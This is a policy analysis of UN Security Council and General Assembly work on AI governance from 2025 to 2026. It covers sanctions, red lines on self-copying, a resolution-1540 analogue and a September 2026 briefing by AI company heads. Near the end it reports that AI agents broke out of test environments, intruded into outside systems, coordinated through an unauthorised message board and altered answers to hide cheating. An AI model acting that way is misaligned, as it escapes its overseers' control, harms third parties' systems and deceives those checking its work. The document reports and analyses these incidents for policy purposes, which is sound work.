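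Bizimana wanted the Council to write AI into the mandates of peace operations where appropriate, much as Greece had suggested in April. A mission can already use software for its existing tasks, as the South Korean peacekeepers in South Sudan were doing. Adding AI to the mandate would mainly make it easier to request money and staff, because the General Assembly bases mission budgets on the tasks the Council sets. The mandate could also require safeguards, such as limits on how long a mission may keep its data.

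These were probably the least controversial proposals of the debate, since even China and the United States had spoken in favour of AI in peacekeeping. But agreement on them is not necessarily progress on governing AI, because the Council could use AI well and still have no influence on how anyone else uses it.

### Responding to an AI incident

Balakrishnan's most interesting suggestion was that "we cannot rule out" a role for the Council in coordinating the response to an AI incident. The Council would need no new powers to begin. Any UN member or the Secretary-General may bring a dangerous situation to its attention. The president must call a meeting if a Council member asks for one, and the Charter lets the Council investigate.

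The Council lacks a way to find out what happened in an incident involving AI. Suppose an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) disables part of a country's electricity grid. The country traces the attack to a data centre in a neighbouring state and suspects its government, but the neighbour says nobody ordered it. Before the two start retaliating, someone needs to find out whether a person gave the instruction, whether copies of the agent are still running, and who can stop them. The records needed to establish this may belong to a company in a third country, and the company could have good commercial and legal reasons for not sharing them.

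The UN has partly solved this problem for chemical and biological weapons. The Secretary-General keeps lists of experts and laboratories that governments have put forward, and can send a team without the Council's permission when a state reports an attack. Ban Ki-moon used this mechanism in Syria in 2013, when he was Secretary-General. States could compile a similar list of people able to examine AI systems and their logs. They also have a directory of government contacts for cyber incidents, launched in 2024, which they could use for AI.

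An AI team would have to work much faster than the inspectors in Syria, who could collect soil and blood samples days after an attack. A company or government can delete logs in seconds, and an agent may do more damage while diplomats arrange funding for the team's travel. States would have to agree in advance that developers and data centres must preserve certain records. If the system belonged to a permanent member, that member could veto a Council investigation but not a discussion, which might be enough to give the two governments in the example a reason to wait.

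### Sanctions on people who misuse AI

Lithuania's representative, Rasma Ramoškaitė, went further. She wanted the Council to establish accountability, including "targeted sanctions against those who misuse AI" to threaten peace. Targeted sanctions typically freeze the money of particular people or companies and ban the people from travelling. The Council first passes a resolution that sets out who qualifies. A committee of all fifteen Council members then adds names by consensus, so a single member can keep a name off the list.

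Several sanctions regimes already cover people who direct attacks on civilians, whatever weapons they use, so the Council needs no new category for a militia leader who does this with AI. A separate AI criterion would make more difference for people less directly involved, such as someone who knowingly adapts targeting software for the militia or runs a deepfake campaign to break up its peace talks. But "misuse" would need a definition that does not include every programmer whose work someone else uses to do harm.

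A bigger problem is that permanent members can veto sanctions against themselves and the governments they protect. Lithuania's Ramoškaitė spoke at length about Russian aggression, but Russia can veto new sanctions. Malaysia wanted the Council to punish abuses of AI and take "immediate and concrete actions" against Israel, according to the United Nations transcript of the last day, but the United States had vetoed a draft on the Middle East eight days earlier. Nepal's request for a framework to hold both states and non-state actors to account faces the same problem. In practice, AI sanctions would reach only armed groups, criminals and governments without a protector among the permanent members. Such sanctions would be worth having, but they are not what Lithuania or Malaysia had in mind.

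### The call for AI red lines

Guatemala's foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, wanted the Council to consider red lines on AI systems improving themselves, copying themselves or helping with weapons of mass destruction. A red line here is something nobody may do, whatever the benefit.

On 22 September, Maria Ressa had presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines to the General Assembly. Its signatories wanted governments to agree internationally on red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and to ensure the agreement was enforced. Bengio, who mentioned the call in his briefing, had signed it alongside Nobel laureates, former heads of state and some employees of the leading AI companies.

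The call itself was short and left governments to decide where the lines should be. Its organisers gave examples of uses to prohibit, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, or letting it impersonate people. They also gave examples of prohibited system behaviour, including AI systems copying themselves and continuing to run when someone tries to shut them down. Martínez's list resembles a statement that Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, had signed in Beijing in March 2024. They wanted no AI system to be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

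The argument for red lines is that they require little agreement between governments. Governments that disagree about privacy, jobs and trade may still all prefer that nobody releases a program that helps terrorists make a plague. It also makes sense to forbid irreversible harms in advance, because punishment would come too late.

The argument against them is mostly about where to draw the lines. Bengio had noted that companies were already starting to use AI in AI research, so a ban on self-improvement that covered this would prohibit existing practice. If the ban covered only research with no human involvement, a company could comply by having one employee approve each step with little scrutiny. A workable rule would have to state how much of the work people must understand and check, and governments would need a way to verify that they do.

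Whether an AI helps with weapons is also a question of degree. A chatbot that explains how viruses reproduce is helping in a sense, as is a textbook. Researchers can measure how much an AI helps by giving one group of volunteers the AI and another only the internet, then comparing how well each plans a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. States would still have to decide how large a difference to allow.

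Self-copying is probably the easiest of the three to test. Researchers can put a system in an isolated network with access to its own files and some money, and see whether it manages to rent a server and start a copy there. But the result does not settle what a red line should forbid. A ban on actually escaping is easy to justify but has no effect until a system has escaped. A ban on being able to escape would apply earlier, but it would also stop the development of systems that have never done anything wrong, and capable agents need many of the same skills for ordinary office work. Governments that find the second ban excessive will probably adopt the first, which is much less useful.

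The Council could in theory act faster than a treaty conference, because a decision its fifteen members agreed on in the morning could bind the world by the evening. This speed appeals to people who think time is short but alarms those who want a say. American opposition to international control of AI made such a decision unlikely. In November 2026, five weeks before the deadline in the call, Guterres was still asking governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

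### How resolution 1540 works

Morocco's model was a resolution that the Council adopted on 28 April 2004, after it emerged that a Pakistani engineer, Abdul Qadeer Khan, had run a network that sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The main treaties on weapons of mass destruction were written for governments and had gaps in their coverage of private dealers and terrorists. A new treaty would have taken years to negotiate, and the countries most useful to smugglers could have refused to join.

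The Council instead used Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it take binding measures once it has found a threat to peace. Usually the threat is a particular war or government. In resolution 1540, the Council declared that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was itself a threat, and on that basis gave every state the same duties.

First, states may not support any non-state actor that tries to make, obtain, move or use such weapons. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation acting without a state's lawful authority, so a licensed chemical company doing licensed work is not one. Second, each state must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from doing, attempting, assisting or financing any of these things.

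The duty that takes the most work concerns "related materials", the resolution's term for materials, equipment and technology that people could use to make the weapons. States must keep account of sensitive items, guard them, police their borders and control exports. The resolution requires only that these measures be "appropriate" and "effective", which leaves each government a good deal of freedom. A country with no nuclear industry, for example, does not need the same laws as France.

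To monitor how states carry out these duties, the Council set up a committee of its fifteen members and asked states to send it a first report within six months. Experts compare each report with the duties and record in a table which laws the country has. The committee also connects governments that need help with others that offer it. It has no inspectors, cannot prosecute anyone, and is not a sanctions committee. The Council created it for two years and has repeatedly extended its mandate, most recently to 2032.

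Reporting was slow at first. By April 2006, eighteen months after the deadline, 129 states had reported and 62 had not. More than 180 have now reported at least once. The reports have made it much easier to see which states lack which laws, and many countries have passed new ones. The reports are weaker evidence about what happens at the border, because a government can copy a model law from its neighbour without hiring customs officers to apply it.

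Several governments complained that the Council was acting as a legislature. States normally choose whether to accept a treaty, but here fifteen states, including the five permanent members, all with nuclear weapons, had written general rules for nearly two hundred, with no time limit. India, which was not on the Council, raised this objection at an open debate six days before the vote. Pakistan, which was a member, had similar doubts but voted in favour after the sponsors changed the draft, and the resolution passed unanimously.

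Its supporters fairly replied that the danger was urgent, the gap was real, and the sponsors had spent months discussing the text with others. The Council also promised that nothing in the resolution would alter states' rights and duties under existing treaties. But these points don't remove the objection in principle that the Council decides for itself when a matter is urgent enough for it to make law.

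### What an AI version would control

The rules would first need to define which AI they cover. A resolution on "AI" in general would include spam filters. Governments could control chips instead, but hospitals and banks need those too, and chip limits are the subject of a separate argument about verification and trade. The closest parallel to the original is a resolution on AI systems that substantially help make a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Governments would use tests like those described above to decide which systems qualify. A limit based only on size would become outdated as smaller models gained the same capabilities.

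The item to guard would then be the model's weights, the numbers developers set during training that hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model and can often train it to stop refusing requests.

The duties could follow those of 2004 fairly closely. States would not give covered models to groups that want such weapons. They would make it a crime to steal these models' weights, or to use any AI system to plan a chemical attack. They would also require developers to test new models before release, protect the weights of those that fail, refuse dangerous requests from customers, and keep records. Companies that rent out large amounts of computing power would have to identify their customers.

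This would require little work from most countries, since they have no company that builds such models. Most of the burden would fall on the United States and China, which have most of the necessary computing power. An AI version would be simpler than the original in one way, because the original needed almost every country to act, since a smuggler of centrifuge parts could use almost any badly run port. But the resolution would achieve little unless both the United States and China enforced it, and either could veto it.

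A committee could check compliance roughly as the 1540 committee does. Each government would report its laws, name the authority responsible, and state how many models it had tested and what it required of those that failed. Experts would look for gaps. A stricter version would let specialists from another country repeat some of the tests, so that the committee would not have to rely only on what states reported. The details of the tests would have to stay secret, because a good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen is partly a guide to designing one.

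Part of this might be possible without a new resolution. Resolution 1540 already requires states to forbid private groups to make these weapons, whatever tools the groups use. Its definition of related materials includes technology on a country's own control list that could be used to design the weapons. A government could put the weights of a dangerous model on its list and argue that the resolution covers them. The 1540 committee could encourage other states to do the same and ask them about AI in their next reports. "Technology" is a broad word, and the risk is the one the resolution addresses, though someone might object that the Council did not have such software in mind in 2004.

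### Where copying breaks the model

The comparison with uranium fails because taking inventory doesn't reveal that a model has been copied. Careful accounting will reveal the theft of a kilogram of enriched uranium, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so the developer may never learn of the theft.

Guarding borders does not help either. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive in a coat pocket. Over an ordinary fast connection of a billion bits per second, the transfer takes

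(10¹² × 8) ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours, and no customs officer sees it. The thief can then make a thousand more copies for almost nothing. A bomb-maker can use a piece of uranium only once.

Nobody can recall a model after its developer publishes the weights, either. Inspectors who find a hidden store of nerve agent can make the world safer by destroying it. But if somebody discovers a year after publication that a model gives useful advice on nerve agents, deleting the official page has little effect, because nobody could visit every computer that holds a copy of a popular open model such as Meta's Llama.

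An AI version would therefore have to rely almost entirely on measures taken before the first copy gets out, namely testing and security at the companies that train the most capable models. Most of resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, still makes sense after something has gone missing, because a thief has to move, store and sell the material, which gives the police several chances to intervene. They may get only one chance with software.

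That would make rules about publication unavoidable. Many governments and researchers value open models, which let a university in Nairobi study and adapt a system without asking an American company. Banning open models would worsen the dependence that African speakers complained about. A narrow rule could let every model that passes the weapons tests stay open. But it would require developers to keep some of the best models closed, and poorer countries would reasonably want something in return, such as supervised access.

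Physical things are easier to control. A person who has a perfect recipe for a pathogen still needs equipment, ingredients and skill, and resolution 1540 already covers many of those. Firms that make DNA to order can also check their orders. If AI makes the recipes easier to get, controlling the ingredients becomes more important, so the best response modelled on resolution 1540 might be to enforce resolution 1540 itself properly. This would not address loss of control over AI. It also would not restrain armies, because resolution 1540 deals with non-state actors, so states that wanted limits on each other's targeting software would need a separate agreement.

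### What needs a vote

Some of these proposals could begin without any decision by the Council, at least in a small way.

| Proposal | What could start without a resolution | What would need one |
|---|---|---|
| Regular briefings (Slovenia) | A presiding state invites the Secretary-General | A standing request for reports |
| Map of military AI (Sierra Leone) | UN researchers use public sources | A formal Council request to all states for information |
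| AI for missions and sanctions panels (Denmark, Guyana) | Staff use it for tasks they already have | New tasks or powers |
| Incident response (Singapore) | A member calls a meeting | Sanctions or other binding measures |
| Targeted sanctions (Lithuania) | Committees list people who meet existing criteria | A new AI criterion |
| Red lines (Guatemala) | All fifteen members agree on a presidential statement | A binding prohibition |
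| Rules like resolution 1540 (Morocco) | The existing committee asks states about AI | New duties for every state |

The measures in the middle column still face obstacles. The Secretariat has to find the money, and the committees work by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. But a Council president who wants a briefing can usually hold one, because no permanent member can veto it.

This proposal has also seen the most movement. Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, promised during the debate that Latvia would continue South Korea's work when it joined the Council in 2026. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that France held a high-level meeting on AI and international security during its presidency in September 2026. Guterres briefed an open debate on technology and conflict that November. The Council has thus heard about AI repeatedly, but individual members chose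 the subject each time, which is not quite the regular arrangement Slovenia wanted.

Terrorism may have been a topic on which the Council could agree on a text that mentioned AI. The Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years on 11 September 2026, after reportedly tense talks, including over the language on new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Such a statement could mention terrorists' use of AI without giving the Council authority over AI in general.

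There is no sign that the Council had adopted AI sanctions, red lines or a new resolution like 1540 by early December 2026. One reason is that the sponsors lacked seats. Slovenia, Sierra Leone and Guyana left the Council three months after the debate, along with South Korea. Lithuania, Guatemala and Morocco had no seats, so they could not put their ideas to a vote.

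## October 2025 to August 2026: what followed the debate

South Korea left the Council on 31 December 2025, so it had to pursue its work on AI elsewhere. Other governments also did most of their AI work outside the Council, in APEC, in the General Assembly, and at a summit in Spain. Much of this would have happened without Lee's debate, because it followed from plans governments had made before September 2025.

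### The APEC AI Initiative

Lee kept his promise to the Council about an APEC initiative. APEC's leaders met in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 31 October and 1 November 2025 and endorsed an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030. According to APEC (2025), they want economic growth from AI, more members taking part in the change, and more investment in data centres and the energy to run them.

The text commits the members to very little. The leaders encourage each economy to review how ready it is for AI, exchange policies with others, and train officials, workers and small businesses, but the reviews and exchanges are explicitly voluntary. They also acknowledge that members take different approaches to AI policy. Two APEC working groups will jointly review progress every year until 2030, though the leaders set no targets. The most tangible result is an Asia-Pacific AI Center for training and sharing information,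 which South Korea alone will fund and run.

The leaders do not mention weapons, war or loss of control. "Responsible use", Lee's theme in New York, appears once, in a sentence about making consumers more confident in AI.

The APEC initiative probably succeeded because it dealt with growth and training, and nobody asked members to limit anything. APEC works by consensus, and five weeks earlier the United States, China and Russia had taken positions in the Security Council that would have been hard to reconcile in a common text. Their agreement in Gyeongju is therefore weak evidence that they could agree on security.

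The debate probably did not produce the initiative either. Five weeks is a short time for 21 economies to negotiate a five-year programme, and South Korea was chairing APEC all that year. Lee most likely used the debate to announce a text that officials were already drafting.

### Lee's later speeches on AI

Lee spoke about AI again in June 2026 as a guest at the G7 summit in Évian, France. At a session on development aid, which was shrinking, he said it was of the "utmost importance" to share the benefits of AI with all countries. Audouin (2026) reported his remarks for the South Korean government's website in *President proposes sharing of AI with world, has chat with Trump*.

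Lee developed this idea in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He proposed a "global AI basic society", in which everyone benefits from AI, according to the Korean text in 김 (2026), *17분 연설에 무려 ‘19번’…이 대통령이 유엔총회서 강조한 ‘이 단어’*. South Korea was starting at home with AI-based basic medical care and would extend the approach to welfare, work, housing and culture. To share this with other countries, it would set up a "Global AI Hub" where international organisations, development banks, companies and universities could work together. Lee also wanted to use AI against climate change, disease, hunger and refugee crises, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows efforts to help swiftly resume US-N. Korea dialogue* (2026).

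Early in the speech, Lee said that drones and other new technologies were quickly changing war and seriously challenging human rights and international law. But his proposals on AI were about sharing its benefits. He asked the Security Council for help with peace on the Korean peninsula, which is understandably more urgent for a South Korean president.

Lee had raised concerns in 2025 about AI escaping human control and about a "silicon curtain" between countries. He was now mostly pursuing the second, which answers part of what the African speakers had asked for. How much the hub would help them depends on whether it offers training and computing power or only finished programs from foreign suppliers.

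Larger countries were making competing offers. In June 2026, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on AI and economic growth. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, as *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes. South Korea's hub could appeal to governments that do not want to choose between the United States and China, but it will compete with countries that have far more computing power.

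### The Scientific Panel and the American vote against it

The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, four weeks before Lee's debate, so neither resulted from it.

No state had asked for a vote on the resolution in August 2025, but the United States asked for one when Guterres presented his 40 candidates for the Panel. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2 (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about seventy states did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian candidate, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The members' terms run until February 2029.

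Two of the Panel's members are from the United States and one is from South Korea, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Although the Panel has American members, the US representative called it and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence." She told the UN to concentrate on its core missions, naming international peace and security first.

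The United States seems to object to UN involvement in AI generally, even though this argument, taken literally, supports discussing AI in the Security Council. Ten weeks earlier, it had also voted against an Assembly resolution on military AI, which is clearly a matter of peace and security. Moving the subject to a different part of the UN would therefore not resolve its objection.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The Panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with what AI could do, according to the United Nations press release. It estimated that the software tasks AI agents could handle were doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it. Over twelve months, this means growth by a factor of between

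2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8.

If the trend held, agents in September 2026 could do tasks three to eight times as large as agents could when Lee opened the debate. A committee that met once a year would then always be discussing much weaker systems than those in use by its next meeting.

The Panel also documented links between severe mental health harm and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. Bengio had mentioned such cases to the Council to show that companies could not fully control their products. Now 38 colleagues had joined him and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, in making a similar point, which makes it harder to dismiss as one scientist's opinion.

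The Panel said that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Bengio had argued in the Council that states should prepare even for improbable disasters. As co-chairs, he and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought making them would politicise the Panel's work. This was probably wise, since the world's leading AI power had voted against the Panel's appointment, but it means somebody else has to turn the findings into proposals.

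### The first Global Dialogue

That was partly the purpose of the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, 163 countries sent delegations, about twice the number of speakers in the Council's open debate. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts total attendance at more than 3,000, including over 60 ministers. For Brazil and other states that considered the Council too small to discuss AI policy, this was a better forum.

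The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months. Governments ranked first the building of skills, equipment and institutions that a country needs to develop and govern AI. Most of the other groups that replied put safety first. The split resembles the one between Choi and Bengio in the Council, and it suggests that many governments worried more about missing out on AI than about its risks. Submissions were voluntary, so the ranking may not reflect public opinion.

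At the Dialogue, Guterres called for controls on autonomous weapons, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. The United States took part despite its objections, but sent a White House adviser rather than a minister. The adviser spoke about economic growth and liberty.

The meeting produced a co-chairs' summary but no binding agreement. The chairs' conclusions, as reported in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, were very general. They concluded, for instance, that AI holds promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks, and that gaps in infrastructure, data and skills persist. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, still considered the meeting a rare opportunity at a time when countries have fewer and fewer places to cooperate. Experts convened by Tanner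 and colleagues two weeks after the meeting were also fairly positive, though some found the discussion abstract. They pointed out that the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, while the Panel's mandate lasts three years.

That session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and South Korea will help to run it. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed Jihoon Cha, the ambassador who had organised Lee's debate, as co-chair with Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis. Cha's work on the debate may have helped him get the position. If so, his appointment is one of the debate's few practical results for South Korea. The co-chairs write the summary of what governments have said, so the position also gives the country more influence than it would otherwise have had after leaving the Council.

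### Military AI in the General Assembly

In autumn 2025, South Korea and the Netherlands submitted a follow-up to resolution 79/239, their 2024 text on military AI, to the General Assembly's First Committee. Member states adopted the follow-up as resolution 80/58 on 1 December. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, member states decided to hold a three-day informal meeting in Geneva to discuss Guterres's report on military AI and possible next steps.

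| General Assembly vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/239, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| Resolution 80/58, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |

South Korea's foreign ministry said the First Committee had approved the text amid growing attention to military AI after the Council debate President Lee chaired, Kayla Lee reported in the *Diplomacy Journal*. The voting figures don't clearly support that link. The text won eight more votes in favour than in 2024, but eleven more states took part, and the share in favour fell slightly, from 96 to 94 percent.

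The process was also under way before the debate. Resolution 79/239 had asked Guterres for a report, in which he recommended further talks, and the new resolution arranged them. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) calls the Geneva meeting the second stage of a process that began in 2024. The debate gave Guterres a large audience for his recommendation, but the new resolution would almost certainly have passed without the debate.

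The biggest change was that the United States, which had voted for the 2024 resolution, now voted against, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States said the new text risked leading to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology" and over American soldiers. Michael Kratsios had told the Council something similar in September. A three-day discussion followed by a factual summary would not give anyone control over soldiers, so the American worry must have been about what might come later.

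Burundi's vote is odder because its foreign minister had told the Council in September that he wanted an international expert mechanism on the risks AI poses to peace.

The First Committee also approved a resolution about AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The resolution calls on nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps to keep humans in ultimate control of these weapons. Human control had seemed uncontroversial in the Council, but almost a third of the states that took part in the vote opposed the resolution or abstained. The United States also voted against this one.

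The Geneva meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and was open to companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), participants discussed examples including the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran during air strikes that spring. The United States, which had perhaps the most recent experience of using such software in a large air campaign, did not attend, so it was not there to explain how its officers checked the targets.

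Many participants worried that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and lead to escalation or more civilian deaths. They discussed remedies ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia strongly opposed anything binding. Most agreed only that further talks would be useful. Song Si-Jin, a South Korean ambassador, suggested that states spend the next few months considering what the Assembly could do that autumn.

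This was modest, but the Assembly now had a procedure that the Council lacked. Governments had submitted their views, Guterres had reported on them, states had discussed his report, and a summary would go back to the committee that drafts the next resolution. Each step provided material for the next, regardless of which country held the chair.

### The military AI summit in Spain

After voting against resolution 80/58, the United States said it would welcome talks on military AI outside the UN. Spain hosted such talks two months later, at the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. But the United States did not endorse the summit's outcome document, "Pathways to Action", and neither did China.

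Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration at first, according to Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report as published in Dawn. They accepted 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". More than 60 countries had endorsed the document from the Seoul summit in 2024. By late February the new declaration had 40 endorsements, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. A later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45, including South Korea, Pakistan, Kenya and two of the Council's permanent members, France and Britain.

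Some of the missing countries may have had no objection to the principles. Delegates told Reuters that tensions between the United States and its European allies made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. This would fit the absence of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland from the Spanish list, since they rely heavily on American protection against Russia. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Finland, Romania and Ukraine signed.

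Lee had asked countries at the debate to unite behind responsible use, and Guterres had praised the REAIM summits, so the third summit was the first test of countries' support after the debate. Fewer countries signed than before, and the number of major military powers signing fell by one. The debate can hardly have caused the fall in support, but it did not prevent it. RSIS doubted that there would be a fourth summit and thought that any such summit should aim for more than another document.

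### The Council after South Korea

On the day South Korea's term ended, Slovenia, Denmark, France and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international peace. Slovenia, which was also leaving the Council, had initiated it. The four members promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI" for the Council's mandate, which is UN language for keeping a subject under consideration, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. They also said the use of AI must comply with international law.

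The statement is the most plausible direct result of the debate in the Council itself. Slovenia had asked in September for regular briefings, and the statement came three months later from members that had all supported a Council role. The active group was small. At least eight members had wanted the Council to be involved in some way, but only half of them joined the statement, and South Korea did not. The statement is not a Council decision. The Stimson Center thought its careful wording was useful because it let interested members continue without first settling whether the Council should govern AI.

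There is no sign of a formal Council meeting devoted to AI between October 2025 and August 2026. In March 2026, Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* concluded that the Council was "not yet wired for purpose". It attributed the lack of agreed texts to divisions among members, particularly the permanent ones.

Its main suggestion was an informal expert group on technology and peace, made up of interested Council members. Some members had formed a similar group on climate change in 2020 without waiting for the others to agree. Another suggestion was to collect in one document all the wording on technology that the Council has already accepted. This could help because a diplomat who objects to a sentence about AI has a weaker case if their government already approved the same sentence in a peacekeeping resolution.

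In *Aware but Unwired*, New York University's Center on International Cooperation reached a similar conclusion that September. The Council has debated AI repeatedly, but *Aware but Unwired* finds that it still has no systematic way to use the expertise that other parts of the UN are building up. The Council also does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries. For example, it could ask for every regular report on the war in Sudan to include information about the deepfakes that have circulated during the conflict.

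Two of the gaps the Center describes concern responsibility and law. The Council is used to dealing with governments and armed groups it can identify, but an attack that uses AI may involve a private company, software that is hard to inspect, and servers in several countries. It is also unclear when such an attack would justify the finding that Article 39 of the UN Charter requires before the Council can take binding measures. An invasion obviously would, but large numbers of forged videos that cause a ceasefire to collapse are harder to classify.

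The legal difficulty is probably smaller than the political one. Article 39 does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has already read the term broadly in resolution 1540.

The fifth gap the Center identifies is that the Council has been slow to use AI in its own work, from mediation to monitoring sanctions. The Center considers a new subsidiary body or agenda item unrealistic because the permanent members do not agree enough. That may be too pessimistic about an agenda item, since no permanent member could veto it, but an item that several major powers resented might achieve little. The Center would prefer that the Council adapt its existing tools and, like Slovenia, recommends recurring briefings on AI.

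The members held an informal interactive dialogue on 2 September 2026, a week before the Center published its report. This is a private conversation with invited guests that does not count as a Council meeting. They discussed practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, the part of the debate on which the United States and China had been closest to agreement.

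## September 2026: AI company heads address the Council

France presided over the Security Council in September 2026 and, like South Korea a year earlier, held a meeting on AI during the General Assembly's busiest week. AI was already a common subject in the Assembly. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) found that 128 of the 194 speeches in the general debate mentioned it, compared with five four years before. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the Council meeting on 23 September, a ministerial-level briefing rather than an open debate. France seems to have arranged it quickly, since Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l'ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026) reported that only nine days earlier a French diplomatic source had described it as likely.

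Yoshua Bengio was to speak first, followed by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reported that two other chief executives would then join remotely: Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models. AI companies had sent speakers to the Council before, but never three chief executives at once.

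It was also the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. None of South Korea's four questions in 2025 were about that danger.

Barrot compared the state of AI to the dawn of the atomic age and to HAL 9000, the runaway computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to 尚 and 谭, he said AI should become more capable only as fast as people learn to understand, assess and control its risks, and he urged states to write common rules within the UN. His position was bolder than France's in 2025, when it wanted the Council to act only where it could add something.

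France argued that AI belonged in the Council because it gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. This is a sound argument about misuse, but it does not cover loss of control, which can cause harm without anyone intending it. A better argument for the Council to address loss of control emerged the same day, when Australia's prime minister disclosed in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Vivian Balakrishnan of Singapore had warned in 2025 that this kind of incident could cause misunderstandings between states.

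### What had happened since Lee's debate

The best-documented incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from closed test environments during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. That is an average of about one action every 25 seconds. The UN's Scientific Panel reported that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

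OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during tests. The intrusion in Australia happened in June, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

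Bengio told the Council that the agents had broken out of their test environments, attacked computers together and altered their answers to hide their cheating. "They took actions that would be crimes if ..." he said. This is much stronger evidence for loss of control than the chatbot cases he had cited in 2025, but it falls short of his worst case, in which people cannot stop a system.

In 2025, he forecast that AI could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The earlier date looks more plausible now than it did then. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but agents still fail at much ordinary work.

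Bengio had also expected progress to speed up as companies used AI for AI research, and this seems to have begun in at least one company. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Help from AI probably explained most of the difference. However, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

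If Bengio's ten-year estimate assumed the old pace of progress, and that pace doubled everywhere after the first year, the remaining nine years of progress would take four and a half, and the later date would move from 2035 to early 2031. One company's results on well-specified tasks are not enough to justify assuming such a doubling, but the calculation shows how sensitive the forecast is to the pace of progress.

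Amodei gave the Council a more hopeful example of progress, Anthropic's announced discovery of a new molecular machine that he said might turn out to be a gene-editing mechanism. But CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his former team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and Anthropic said it did not train Claude on users' conversations.

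### What the briefers proposed

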